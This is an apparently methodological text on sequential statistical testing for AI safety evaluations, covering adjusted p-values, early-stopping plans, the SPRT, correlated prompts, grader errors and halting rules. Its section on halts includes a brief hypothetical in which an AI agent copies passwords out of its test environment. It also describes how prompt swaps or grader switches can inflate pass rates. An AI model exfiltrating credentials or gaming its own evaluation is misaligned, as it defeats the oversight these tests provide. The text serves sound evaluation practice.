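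In the Pocock case, the evaluator imagines tightening the boundary until the result only just crosses it, which means lowering the threshold from 0.0158 to 0.01 at all five looks. A plan with those thresholds has an overall error rate of about 3.3%, so the repeated p-value is 0.033.

The adjusted value of 0.0325 is close to 0.033 only by coincidence. For the O'Brien–Fleming run, the repeated p-value is about 0.03, but the adjusted p-value is 0.0005. The repeated p-value covers the chance of crossing the stricter boundary at any of the five looks, including the three that never took place. Under an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, most of that chance comes from the later looks.

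An evaluator can calculate the repeated p-value at every planned look, even if the run continues after crossing the boundary. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that it ever falls to 0.05 or below is still at most 5%. This makes it useful for monitoring a run in progress, but it is usually too cautious as a summary of a run that has stopped. In Proschan and colleagues' example, it would be 0.013. That figure includes some sequences that could not have occurred because the trial would already have stopped. Removing them reduces it to 0.010, which is the score-ordering p-value.

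*Adjusted inference for multiple testing procedure in group sequential designs* (2023) describes a related measure, the sequential p-value, which is the smallest level at which the test could reject the null hypothesis at the current look or any earlier one. The paper extends it to studies that test several hypotheses. The researcher calculates an adjusted sequential p-value for each hypothesis and compares it with the error limit for the whole study. An evaluator who tests a model for several kinds of harm, with interim looks, could use this method instead of publishing a separate threshold for every harm at every look.

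### The case for reporting only the bound

The trial-wide bound needs no ordering. If a result crosses the evaluator's preset boundary at any planned look, "p < 0.05" is correct. Readers can check this claim using only the plan and the look p-value.

The trial-wide bound is also hard to exaggerate, because the evaluator fixes it before the run. An evaluator who is free to choose the ordering for the adjusted p-value after seeing the data could report 0.007 instead of 0.050 for 1 harmful answer in 58. Proschan and colleagues accept that there is no unique p-value after a run with several looks, and they urge researchers to choose the method of calculation in advance, along with the boundary.

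The adjusted p-value is also a less accurate measure of evidence than it appears. Under stagewise ordering, it cannot be smaller than the error already used at earlier looks. In the Pocock design, a stop at the third look gives an adjusted value of at least 0.0275. A look p-value of 0.015 becomes about 0.036, and one of 0.00001 becomes 0.0275. The look p-values differ by a factor of 1,500, but the adjusted values differ by a factor of only about 1.3.

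The floor exists because stagewise ordering ranks every crossing at the first two looks above every crossing at the third, even if the earlier result barely reached the threshold. Likelihood-ratio ordering has no floor and would give about 0.00001 in the second case. PANDA cites Cook's *P-Value Adjustment in Sequential Clinical Trials* (2002) for the view that likelihood-ratio ordering captures the level of evidence more reliably than the other methods. Statisticians disagree about which adjusted p-value best measures evidence, and reporting the bound avoids choosing between them.

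According to SAS, stagewise ordering can't rank every result in two-sided designs that can stop early to accept the null hypothesis, because the results that let such a run continue may fall into two separate ranges. If the design can also stop early to reject the null hypothesis, the software uses stagewise ordering for results in either rejection region and likelihood-ratio ordering for the rest.

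### The case for reporting the adjusted p-value

Every successful run under the same plan has the same trial-wide bound, so the bound can't help readers compare two runs and is little use to readers who want a stricter standard than the evaluator's. Someone who wants less than a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model learns nothing useful from "p < 0.05". With adjusted p-values, that reader can tell that a run at 0.0005 meets the standard and a run at 0.0325 doesn't.

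An evaluator who follows the convention and reports "p < 0.05" after an O'Brien–Fleming stop can also make strong evidence look marginal, because readers are used to seeing that wording beside results that only just reached significance.

The adjusted p-value also keeps the ordinary meaning of a p-value. It is uniformly distributed under the null hypothesis, so a researcher can compare it with any error limit or combine it with p-values from other independent studies. The look p-value lacks this property because, under the Pocock plan, it is 0.01 or less in 2.9% of null runs instead of 1%.

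The floor is a weaker objection than it first seems, because it is high only if the evaluator chose a boundary that allowed a substantial chance of stopping earlier. An evaluator who wants a small adjusted p-value from an early stop can use an O'Brien–Fleming boundary, for which the floor is 0.000005 for a stop at the second look and about 0.0013 for a stop at the third.

The MERIT-HF trial compared the drug metoprolol with a placebo in 3,991 patients with heart failure and stopped early because fewer patients were dying on the drug. *Effect of metoprolol CR/XL in chronic heart failure* (1999) reports both an unadjusted and an adjusted p-value: "p=0.00009 or adjusted for interim analyses p=0.0062". The adjusted value is about 70 times the unadjusted one but still far below 0.05.

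The plan explains most of the difference. *Data Monitoring Experience in the Metoprolol CR/XL Randomized Intervention Trial* (Feyzi, Julian and colleagues) describes three interim looks, with separate boundaries for benefit and harm. The trial stopped at the second look, where z was 3.807 and the threshold for benefit was 2.98. At the first look, the plan allowed an error of 0.0012 for stopping for benefit and 0.005 for stopping for harm. These add up to 0.0062, so the published figure matches a stagewise calculation that counts earlier stops in either direction.

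Most of that adjusted p-value therefore comes from the chance of stopping because the drug seemed harmful, which has little to do with the evidence that it saved lives. Proschan and colleagues instead define the two-sided stagewise p-value as double the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which would give about 0.0025 here. So two people who both use stagewise ordering can get different p-values if the boundaries for benefit and harm are not symmetrical. A one-sided safety test avoids this ambiguity, but a report would still need to name the method.

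Both sides can accept "p < 0.05" as true. Stagewise p-values are always consistent with the boundary, so any run that crosses it has an adjusted p-value at or below the bound, as 0.0325 is below 0.05. The convention of reporting "p < 0.05" rounds the adjusted p-value up to the bound, and the two sides disagree about how much detail to give. Wikipedia's article is right to reject 0.01 as the overall p-value, but the theory allows an evaluator to report 0.0325.

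### When the look p-value is exact and when it misleads

Some statisticians reject the adjustment altogether. Proschan and colleagues cite a 1983 paper by Dupont for the view that the p-value is the one a fixed-size study would have produced. A p-value defined this way no longer reflects the procedure's error rate, so a value of 0.01 does not imply a 1% chance of passing an unsafe model.

Under stagewise ordering, the look p-value is exact in two situations: when the evaluator planned and carried out only one analysis, and when the run stopped at the first planned look. In both cases, there was no earlier chance to stop. This does not apply to a first look that the evaluator scheduled because the early answers seemed good.

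When an evaluation stops at a later look, the adjusted p-value is at least the larger of the look p-value and the error already used at earlier looks, and at most their sum. These limits show how far off the look p-value could be. For the Pocock run, they are 0.0275 and 0.0375, and the exact adjusted p-value is 0.0325. For the O'Brien–Fleming run, they are 0.0005 and 0.000505.

An evaluator who used a spending function can read from it how much error the earlier looks used. Suppose the previous look came halfway through the planned data and the run stops at the next look with a two-sided p-value of 0.01. With the Pocock version of the function, the error used by the halfway look is 0.031, so the adjusted p-value is at least three times the look p-value. With the O'Brien–Fleming version, the error used is only 0.003, so the adjusted p-value is between 0.01 and 0.013.

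The look p-value is most misleading when the boundary makes early stopping easy and a late look gives a very small p-value. In the Pocock design, a third-look p-value of 0.00001 has an adjusted value 2,750 times as large. But the look p-value is the only one of the three numbers that readers can compare with the threshold at that look. In the disputed case, they should compare the look p-value of 0.01 with Pocock's 0.0158, and the adjusted p-value of 0.0325 with the trial-wide 0.05. Comparing 0.0325 with 0.0158 would wrongly suggest that the run had stopped without crossing its boundary.

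## A worked example: showing that harmful answers are rarer than one in a hundred

The safety plans worked through by hand so far used a limit of 10%, which keeps the samples small. A developer may want to make a stronger claim, for example that fewer than 1% of a model's answers to dangerous requests are harmful. Supporting that claim takes hundreds of answers, so stopping early avoids collecting more of them, and the evaluator can still calculate every probability exactly.

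### Choosing the null hypothesis

An evaluator could start from the wrong null hypothesis, that the harmful rate is at most 1%, and call the model safe unless they can reject it. With 50 answers, they can reject it at the 0.05 level only if at least three are harmful. A model with a harmful rate of 3% has an 81% chance of giving two or fewer harmful answers, so it would usually pass even though its rate is three times the limit.

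Medical researchers make the same mistake. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services*, a systematic review, covers 16 articles that tried to show that one service was no worse than another. In 7 of them, the main argument was that a test had found no significant difference. A small study often finds no significant difference even when there is one.

As in the 10% example, a safety claim needs a null hypothesis that is the opposite of the claim, here that the harmful rate is at least 1%. We then treat the model as unproven until the data reject that hypothesis, so a small sample hurts the developer's case instead of helping it. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) sets up its test of language models this way.

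The hypothesis also has to name a limit above zero. *Addressing common inferential mistakes when failing to reject the null-hypothesis* explains that no amount of data can show that a quantity equals an exact value, because that would require an estimate with no bias and infinite precision. An evaluator can therefore show that a harmful rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

"At least 1%" covers many possible rates, but the evaluator only has to do the calculation for exactly 1%. A model with a higher rate is less likely to pass, so the chance of wrongly passing a model in this range is highest at 1%.

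If a model gives no harmful answers to n prompts, the p-value is 0.99^n. This is 0.61 after 50 prompts and first falls below 0.05 at 299. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also gives 299, as well as 2,995 prompts for a limit of 0.1% and 29,956 for 0.01%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes a shortcut that drug safety specialists use, called the rule of 3. If nobody in a study has a given side effect, its rate is probably below 3 divided by the number of patients. For a limit of 1%, the shortcut gives 300 prompts.

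Showing that a rate is below a high limit takes very little data. Carter and Woolson (2004) give an example in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*. The cancer drug cisplatin causes hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients take a drug meant to prevent this and none loses hearing, researchers can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate among patients who take it is below 31%. Carter and Woolson warn against concluding from such small samples that a treatment is harmless.

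Comparing two models takes much more data. Kaur calculates that if the old model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, an evaluator needs about 3,700 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting that the new model's rate is half that. A test set that is large enough to show that a model's rate is below 1% can therefore be too small to show that it improves on its predecessor.

### A plan with looks at 400 and 1,000 answers

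Suppose an evaluator wants to keep the type I error below 0.05 and plans two looks:

1. After 400 answers, stop and claim that the rate is below 1% if none is harmful.
2. Otherwise continue to 1,000 answers and make the claim if at most four are harmful.

Each answer comes from a different prompt. We assume for now that the answers are independent and graded without error. The number of harmful answers then follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each count when every answer has the same chance of being harmful.

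Mander and Thompson (2010), in *Two-stage designs optimal under the alternative hypothesis*, give an exact formula for two-stage cancer trials that can be adapted to this plan. Write b(i; n) for the probability of exactly i harmful answers in n, and B(i; n) for the probability of i or fewer. The chance that a model at the 1% rate passes is:

b(0; 400) + b(1; 400)·B(3; 600) + b(2; 400)·B(2; 600) + b(3; 400)·B(1; 600) + b(4; 400)·B(0; 600)

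The first term, 0.99^400, is the chance of passing at the first look and equals 0.0180. The other four cover runs that continue and finish with at most four harmful answers. They add up to 0.0236, so the overall error is about 0.042.

The next table gives the p-values for this plan. The adjusted p-value uses stagewise ordering, which ranks a pass at the first look above any result at the second.

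| Result | Look p-value | Adjusted p-value | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 400 | 0.018 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 1 of 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.018 | Yes |
| 2 of 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.020 | Yes |
| 3 of 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 4 of 1,000 | 0.029 | 0.042 | Yes |
| 5 of 1,000 | 0.066 | 0.076 | No |

The two p-values are equal for 0 of 400, because a stop at the first look needs no adjustment. For 4 of 1,000, the look p-value is 0.029 and the other is 0.042. The look p-value is lower because it leaves out models that pass at 400 answers but would have given five or more harmful answers by 1,000. A model with a 1% rate of harmful answers has a 1.3% chance of doing this, which accounts for the difference.

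Medical researchers often skip this adjustment. In 2008, Tatsuki Koyama and Heidi Chen found that analyses of two-stage cancer trials almost always ignored the sampling plan, according to *Statistical inference for extended or shortened phase II studies* (Zhao, Yu and Feng, 2015).

The early look has less of a drawback here than in the plans with bell-curve measurements, because it gives the evaluator a chance to stop at 400 answers without tightening the final threshold. A single analysis of 1,000 answers would also allow at most four harmful ones, because five would give a p-value of 0.066. Allowing four gives that single test an error of only 0.029, and the early look uses part of the remaining allowed error.

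An evaluator should also check how often a good model would pass. A model with a true harmful rate of 0.1% has a 67% chance of passing at the first look and a 99.7% chance of passing overall. Its run uses 598 answers on average, compared with 913 for the smallest single-analysis test that allows four harmful answers. But a model at 0.5%, half the limit, passes only 46% of the time, so failing this test is weak evidence that a model's harmful rate is above 1%.

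Exact sums matter most when harmful answers are rare. If all 400 answers are harmless, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the evaluator knew the rate perfectly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer et al., 2025) found that error bars based on the bell-curve approximation are usually much too small in evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

### Moving the first look to 300

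The evaluator might prefer to look after 300 answers, since 299 harmless ones are enough for a single test. No harmful answers in 300 gives a p-value of 0.049, and four in 1,000 still gives 0.029. Each test passes at the 0.05 level when used alone, but the overall error rises to 0.069:

0.0490 + 0.0287 − 0.0084 = 0.0693

The last number on the left is the chance that a model at the 1% rate would pass both tests.

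To repair the plan by tightening the final threshold, the evaluator would have to reduce the number of harmful answers allowed in 1,000 from four to one. Allowing three gives an overall error of 0.055, and allowing two gives 0.0503, which is still slightly too high. Taking the first look 100 answers earlier makes this reduction necessary because that look uses almost the whole 5%.

### Checking after every answer

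The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), which Abraham Wald published in 1945, lets an evaluator check the result after every answer. The evaluator chooses two rates in advance, for example the unacceptable rate of 1% and a target rate of 0.1%. After each answer, the evaluator divides the probability of all the answers so far at the target rate by their probability at the unacceptable rate.

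The ratio starts at 1. A harmless answer multiplies it by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and a harmful answer multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. The evaluator claims safety when the ratio reaches 1/α, which is 20 for an error limit of 0.05.

If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 1 (0.99 × 0.999/0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1), so the ratio does not grow on average. The chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the evaluator checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of this kind with the same threshold, but its test for failures builds up evidence against a model.

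With these two rates, the evaluator can claim safety after 332 harmless answers in a row. This is 33 more than a single test needs, but the evaluator can stop after any answer. Each harmful answer raises the number of harmless answers required by about 254. For a model at the 0.1% rate, the test takes about 445 answers on average, compared with 598 under the two-look plan.

These numbers depend on the target rate. With a target of 0.5%, the evaluator needs 595 harmless answers in a row, but each harmful answer adds only about 138 to the number required. A low target works well when the evaluator expects the model to give almost no harmful answers, but poorly for a mediocre model. With a target of 0.1%, a model whose true rate is 0.5% has only about an even chance of ever reaching the threshold. Wald's full test therefore has a second, lower threshold at which the evaluator stops without claiming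 safety.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, apply the SPRT to claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Their abstract appears in the 2026 listings of ICML, a machine learning conference. They note that evaluators can easily show that a model can do something, but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it can't. Their null hypothesis, that the model succeeds at the dangerous task at or above a threshold rate, has the same form as the one here.

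According to Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, the sequential test gives the same guarantees as a fixed-size test with up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent. The saving depends on the two rates and the error limits, and a model that has some of the capability can take longer to test.

They also report that "several widely-cited evaluations" with negative findings had too little statistical power for the thresholds their policy claims implied. The abstract doesn't name the evaluations, so it gives no grounds for doubting any particular one. Fifty trials with no successes, for example, are too few to support a claim that the rate is below 1%, because a model with a true rate of 1% has a 61% chance of producing that result.

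Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover tests of several capabilities at once. A Bonferroni correction for five capabilities lowers the error limit for each test from 0.05 to 0.01, so each test needs 459 trials without a success instead of 299. The evaluator needs this correction to make a separate claim about each capability. If the only claim is that all five rates are below 1%, each test can use the full 0.05, because the evaluator can make that claim falsely only if the model passes a test it should fail.

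### Similar prompts and repeated attempts

All these calculations assume that the answers are independent. Suppose the 400 answers in the first look come from 40 prompts with ten attempts each. If the model always answers a given prompt the same way, the evaluator has only 40 observations. A model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts would then have a 67% chance of passing the first look (0.99^40), not 1.8%.

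Real models fall between these extremes. Statisticians measure the similarity of answers within a group by the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent answers and 1 for identical ones. If each group has m answers, the effective sample size is the total number of answers divided by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. This is the number of independent answers that would be about as informative.

*Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, collected 20 answers to each of 120 prompts. Answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.258, so the 2,400 answers carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Kaur shows that with ten answers per group, a correlation of only 0.1 reduces a sample's effective size by almost half.

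In the 400-answer example, this would leave about 210 effective answers and raise the chance of a false pass at the first look to 12%. Kaur warns that putting an effective sample size into a binomial formula gives only a rough answer, and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the harmful rate vary from prompt to prompt. That model gives 6.0%, so the first look alone exceeds the 5% limit under either method.

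A reworded prompt isn't a new observation either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit. In one of its measurements, counting every answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

Grouping doesn't always change the conclusion. *CuRSE-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, has 10,709 culture-specific prompts based on only 1,452 underlying harms. Its main result, a gap in scores on those prompts, was 0.82 when every prompt counted separately and 0.80 after averaging within groups, and the gap was many times larger than its margin of error. The two-look plan has much less room for a change like this, since its overall error is already 0.042.

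Kaur's example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows why a report has to specify what was counted. The card reports that 4 of 328 prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. But the model answered each prompt five times, for 1,640 responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that led to a harmful response, but not the share of responses that were harmful.

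Repeated attempts are still useful for judging each prompt. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared verdicts on single answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with the majority verdict over 20 answers to the same prompt. The single-answer verdict differed from the majority verdict for about 7.5% of prompts. An evaluator can make several attempts at each prompt, count the prompt as harmful if any attempt is harmful, and apply the 400/1,000 plan to prompts instead of answers. The claim then has to be that fewer than 1% of prompts produce a harmful answer within that number of attempts.

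The first 400 prompts also have to be a random selection from the full 1,000. If the file is sorted by topic, the first look may cover only topics on which the model is safe. The 1% limit also applies only to the kind of prompts in the test. Kaur points out that a clean result puts no limit on the rate of harmful answers in real use unless the evaluator can link the test prompts to the ones users will send.

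### Grading errors

A grader that misses harmful answers makes a model look safer than it is. Feng and colleagues show how to adjust the limit. If a grader flags a share TPR of the harmful answers and a share FPR of the harmless ones, a model at the limit p₀ will have a flagged rate of:

FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p₀

Suppose the grader misses one in five harmful answers and never flags a harmless one. A model with a true rate of 1% then appears to have a rate of 0.8%. Its chance of passing the 400/1,000 plan rises from 0.042 to about 0.12, so the evaluator would pass almost three times as many models at the 1% limit as planned.

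False alarms have the opposite effect. If the grader wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless answers, a model that never gives a harmful answer passes 46% of the time, the same as a model with a true rate of 0.5% would with a perfect grader. People can correct false alarms quickly by rechecking the few flagged answers, but to find missed harmful answers they have to reread the unflagged ones, which are nearly the whole sample.

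Feng and colleagues estimate both error rates from a small set of answers that people have graded, then make the pass threshold stricter to allow for uncertainty in those estimates. This is difficult at a limit of 1%, because 100 randomly chosen answers from a model at the limit would contain only about one harmful answer, which is far too few to estimate how often the grader misses harm. An evaluator could add known harmful answers to the set, but would then have to assume that the grader catches them as often as it catches the model's own harmful answers.

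Having the same AI grader rate an answer repeatedly helps little, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) tested this by having models rate each item ten times. Depending on the model and the instructions, the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

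## How the reason for halting affects which number is valid

The 400/1,000 plan assumes that the run ends at one of its two looks, for a reason the evaluator wrote down beforehand. Runs also end because a server fails, the result looks hopeless, or the model does something alarming. The same count of harmful answers can support different p-values, or none, depending on why the run ended.

### Crossing a planned boundary

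If none of the first 400 answers is harmful, the run crosses its boundary at a planned look, so the trial-wide bound of 0.05 and the adjusted p-value of 0.018 are both valid.

Asikanius and colleagues would avoid calling such a result "interim", because the word suggests that a later analysis might overturn the decision. They call the analysis that rejects the null hypothesis the confirmatory analysis, whenever it happens. Once a run has crossed its boundary, the evaluator does not have to collect the remaining 600 answers.

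ICH points out that a trial stopped early for success provides less information on side effects and on particular groups of patients. Similarly, a safety evaluation stopped early provides less information on each kind of harm. Suppose the 400 prompts cover ten kinds of harm equally. Forty harmless answers on one kind rule out only rates of 7.2% or more at the 0.05 level, while 100 harmless answers from a full run would rule out rates of 3% or more. The claim that the rate is below 1% applies to the whole mixture of prompts and not to each kind of harm.

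### Stopping for futility

A futility stop ends a run because it is unlikely to reach its claim. Under the 400/1,000 plan, a fifth harmful answer makes passing impossible, so stopping there doesn't change the outcome. An evaluator can also set a stricter rule, such as stopping at 400 answers if two or more are harmful. If a model at the 1% rate has given exactly two harmful answers by then, it would have only a 6% chance of passing if the run continued.

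After a futility stop, the evaluator can claim neither that the model's harmful rate is below 1% nor that it is above 1%. A model with a true rate of 0.5% would trigger the stricter rule 59% of the time, and even a model at 0.1% would trigger it 6% of the time. To show that a model is unsafe, the evaluator needs a separate test with its own boundary and the null hypothesis that the rate is acceptable.

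A futility rule is non-binding if the evaluator calculates the error rate as if the rule did not exist. The plan's error rate is at most 0.042 whether or not the evaluator follows the rule, because stopping without a claim can only remove chances to pass.

When a stopping rule is binding, the evaluator can set a looser boundary because the plan assumes that the required stops will prevent some errors. For example, if every run with two or more harmful answers in the first 400 must stop, the plan can allow five harmful answers in 1,000 instead of four, with an overall error of 0.039. If the evaluator breaks the rule and continues, the error rises to 0.076.

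ICH generally recommends non-binding futility rules, because the decision to stop often depends on more than the main result. In Asikanius and colleagues' hypothetical trial, the monitoring committee should recommend stopping for futility if the hazard ratio is 1 or higher after 129 events (such as deaths or relapses), or 0.9 or higher after 257. These non-binding rules reduce the trial's chance of detecting a real benefit from 80% to 78%.

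A binding rule would gain little in the safety example. Under the stricter futility rule, a model at 0.1% passes 94% of the time with either final limit, and a model at 0.5% passes 36% of the time instead of 31%. The developer would also have to abandon a disappointing run even if a good reason to continue came up.

### Outages and deadlines

Suppose an outage ends a run after 700 answers, two of them harmful. If the evaluator had planned a single analysis of 1,000 answers and nobody had looked at the results, the ordinary p-value of 0.029 is valid because the model's answers did not affect when the outage happened.

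Under the 400/1,000 plan, the model has already had one chance to pass. The evaluator leaves the first look unchanged, treats the 700 answers as the final look and recalculates only the final threshold. The new threshold allows at most two harmful answers, so the model passes, with an adjusted p-value of 0.039. An outage therefore leaves the ordinary p-value valid for the whole run only if the run could not have stopped with a claim at an earlier look.

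A halt is unrelated to the results if the run would have stopped at the same point whatever the answers were. Some halts at a deadline don't meet this condition. For example, an evaluator might publish 300 harmless answers when the deadline arrives, but would have asked for more time if one had been harmful. If the extended run would have ended at 1,000 answers with the usual limit of four harmful ones, the evaluator was in effect using the plan with looks at 300 and 1,000, which has an error of 6.9%.

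A budget that limits the total amount of text can cause the same problem. Refusals are usually short and harmful answers are often long, so the run ends sooner when the model complies more often. A limit on the number of attempts avoids this.

The evaluator may also have to convince outsiders that nobody stopped the run because of its results. ICH wants companies to keep detailed records of who saw which interim data. An access log for the results page would serve the same purpose in an AI evaluation.

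### Unplanned halts prompted by the results

Suppose an evaluator plans one analysis of 1,000 answers but watches the count and stops as soon as the ordinary p-value falls below 0.05. The evaluator could stop after 299 answers if none is harmful, 473 if one is, 628 if two are, 773 if three are, or 913 if four are.

The error rate depends on how long the evaluator would have continued if the results had been worse. For a model at the 1% rate, the chance of passing is 7.6% if the evaluator would have given up at 500 answers and 11.8% if the limit was 1,000. With no limit, it approaches 100%. No plan records which limit, if any, applied, so the report can't give a bound on the error rate for the whole trial. It can't give an adjusted p-value either, because that requires a list of the earlier points at which the evaluator could have stopped. The evaluator can't fix this by choosing a plausible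 schedule after seeing the data, because the choice could depend on the results.

ICH's draft guideline does not cover unplanned changes, even those an independent monitoring committee proposes in response to unexpected results. An AI evaluator can often remedy an unplanned stop simply by finishing the run. If the evaluator then bases the claim only on the planned analysis of 1,000 answers, the original error limit applies again, because looking at the count does not change the model's answers.

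Clinical trials can't always recover this way. ICH warns that knowing interim results can affect which patients enrol and how investigators assess outcomes, in ways that are "difficult to predict and impossible to adjust for". Seeing the running total could similarly influence human graders, so they should not see it.

If the evaluator can't finish the run, the report can still give the count and explain why the run stopped, but a claim with an error limit requires a new run. An evaluator who wants the option to stop at any time can choose an anytime-valid method before the run starts.

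### Halts because of serious harm

Suppose an evaluator stops a run because an AI agent copied passwords out of its test environment. The finding doesn't need a p-value, because one verified case shows that the agent can do this. Stopping early also can't lead to a false claim that the agent is safe, because the run ends with no such claim.

The rate of harm is less certain, because the run ended on a harmful result. If evaluators always stop at the first harmful answer and divide one by the number of answers so far, their estimates for a model with a true rate of 1% will average 4.7%. Runs that stop early cause most of this error. Stopping at the fifth answer gives an estimate of 20%, and this model has a 4.9% chance of giving a harmful answer within its first five. Evaluators should therefore report that a harmful answer triggered the stop.

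### Results that arrive after the decision

Overrun means results that arrive after the decision to stop. It is likely in tests of agents, whose tasks can take hours, and in tests that rely on expert graders. For example, if an evaluator finds no harm in the first 400 agent runs and stops launching new ones while 40 are still in progress, the results of those 40 runs are overrun.

Clinical trials use a cutoff date to decide which results an analysis includes. In the hypothetical trial from Asikanius and colleagues, staff need about six weeks after the cutoff to enter and clean the data. The analysis excludes events that occur during those weeks.

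An evaluator can set a similar cutoff by defining the look as the first 400 runs started and waiting for all of them to finish. Using the first 400 to finish could make the model seem safer than it is, because an agent that refuses a task finishes quickly. Suppose the true rate of harmful runs is 1%, but half of the harmful runs are still in progress when nearly all the harmless ones have finished. Only about 0.5% of the finished runs are then harmful, so the chance of finding no harmful runs among 400 is 13% instead of 1.8%.

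ICH's draft E20 guideline, dated June 2025, asks companies to report both the interim result and the result on all available data. If the difference between the two estimated effects could alter the balance of benefits and risks, the company should look for an explanation. The draft doesn't recommend specific statistical methods, so it doesn't specify how to combine the two results into one p-value.

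Statisticians have published several ways to do this. John Whitehead's deletion method, from 1992, replaces the look that triggered the stop with a look at all the data. W. J. Hall and Keyue Ding instead combine the p-value at the stop with a separate p-value for the late results. The table applies both to the 40 late runs, weighting the second method by the amount of data:

| Harmful late runs | p-value at the stop | Deletion method | Combined p-values |
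|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 0.018 | 0.012 | 0.031 |
| 1 of 40 | 0.018 | 0.065 | 0.063 |
| 2 of 40 | 0.018 | 0.184 | 0.103 |

A single harmful late run pushes either p-value above 0.05. The first row shows a weakness of the second method: when harm is rare, harmless late runs can raise the p-value. Forty of them raise it from 0.018 to 0.031, because a model at the 1% rate has a 67% chance of producing forty harmless runs in a row.

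The deletion method's 0.065 also includes evaluations that would not have stopped at the first look. Most of it, 0.049, is the chance of one harmful run in the first 400 and none in the next 40. An evaluator who expects overrun can avoid this by using a design that plans for it, such as those Lisa Hampson and Christopher Jennison published in 2013. In these designs, a good result at the look only stops new runs from starting, and the evaluator decides on the claim after the outstanding runs finish. If the plan allows one harmful run among the last 40, a model at the 1% rate has a 1.7% chance of passing this way.

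Asikanius and colleagues argue instead that once a trial has rejected the null hypothesis, later analyses can improve the estimate but can't reverse the rejection. This is correct for the error rate, because the plan already counted the chance of a false claim at the first look. But a reader deciding whether to trust the model should also consider harm found later, so reporting only "0 of 400" after a 401st run turned out to be harmful would be misleading. Reporting both results, as E20 recommends, avoids this and doesn't require deciding which p-value is best.

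ICH's E20 guideline still appears to be a draft as of December 2026. The US Food and Drug Administration's page on it, dated September 2025, lists it as a draft and "Not for implementation". Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation of Technical Requirements for Pharmaceuticals* names a different guideline as adopted in June 2026. GMP Publishing's news page, *ICH*, lists E20 among the drafts that had entered public consultation by November 2025. The same page's short notice of the November 2026 meeting names only a drug stability guideline as adopted, but adds "among other things", so it doesn't completely rule out that E20 was adopted too.

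### Changes to the model, prompts or grader

All these calculations assume that the model, the kind of prompt and the grading stay the same. If any of them changes between looks at the data, you can no longer use the combined count to test one hypothesis about one system.

Suppose one of the first 400 answers is harmful, and the developer patches the model before the evaluator collects the other 600. The plan would allow three more harmful answers. If the new version still gives harmful answers 1% of the time, it has a 15% chance of passing, because the count includes 400 answers from the old version. To pass at the 0.05 level on its own 600 answers, the new version could give at most one harmful answer.

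The evaluator needs to start a new run for the patched model, with new prompts if the developer used the failed prompts to make the patch. Combining p-values from each version isn't enough, because a small combined p-value shows only that at least one version is below the limit.

The report should also mention the versions that failed. If a developer tests ten successive versions that each have a 1% harmful rate and a 5% chance of passing, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

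A model can also change without the evaluator's knowledge, because developers sometimes update models that outsiders use over the internet. Changes to the agent's tools or standing instructions can affect its behaviour too. ICH asks companies to report notable differences between results from before and after an interim analysis. For rare harms, this comparison would usually miss even a doubling of the rate, from 1% in the first 400 answers to 2% in the next 600. Recording the exact version and settings for every answer is a more reliable way to detect changes.

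Changing the prompts can make a model much more likely to pass even if its behaviour on the original prompts has not improved. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 1% of the original prompts, but the evaluator replaces the last 600 with easier ones, to which the model gives harmful answers 0.5% of the time. Its chance of passing rises from 4.2% to about 18%.

A change of grader is easier to repair, because the evaluator can keep all the answers and have the new grader mark them again, including those from the first look. If the old grader found no harmful answers in the first 400 but the new one finds one, the run did not cross its boundary at that look and has to continue to 1,000. The reason for the switch must also not depend on the results, because switching graders only when a model fails would give it a second chance to pass.

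## Evaluations that can stop at any time

An anytime-valid method protects an evaluator who uses the results so far to decide when to look next, whereas a stopping boundary does not. The sequential probability ratio test in the 1% example is anytime-valid, and a betting game shows why its guarantee holds.

### Betting against the null hypothesis

A gambler starts with $1 and bets on each answer before seeing it. The odds are fair for a model that gives harmful answers exactly 1% of the time, so a winning $1 bet pays $100 on "harmful" and about $1.01 on "harmless". If the gambler believes the true rate is 0.1%, they put 99.9% of their money on harmless and 0.1% on harmful. Each harmless answer then multiplies their wealth by about 1.009 and each harmful one by 0.1, the same multipliers as in the sequential test.

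If the model's rate is exactly 1%, every bet is fair, and if the rate is higher, the bets lose money on average. So under the null hypothesis, the gambler's average wealth never exceeds $1. No rule for quitting can raise the average above $1, because the gambler has to decide whether to quit before seeing the next answer.

Suppose the gambler quits on reaching $20 or after n answers, whichever comes first, and let P be the chance of reaching $20. The gambler can't go into debt, so the average final wealth is at least 20 × P. It is also at most 1, so P is at most 1/20. This is true for every n, so it is also true with no limit on the number of answers. For any error limit α:

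P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

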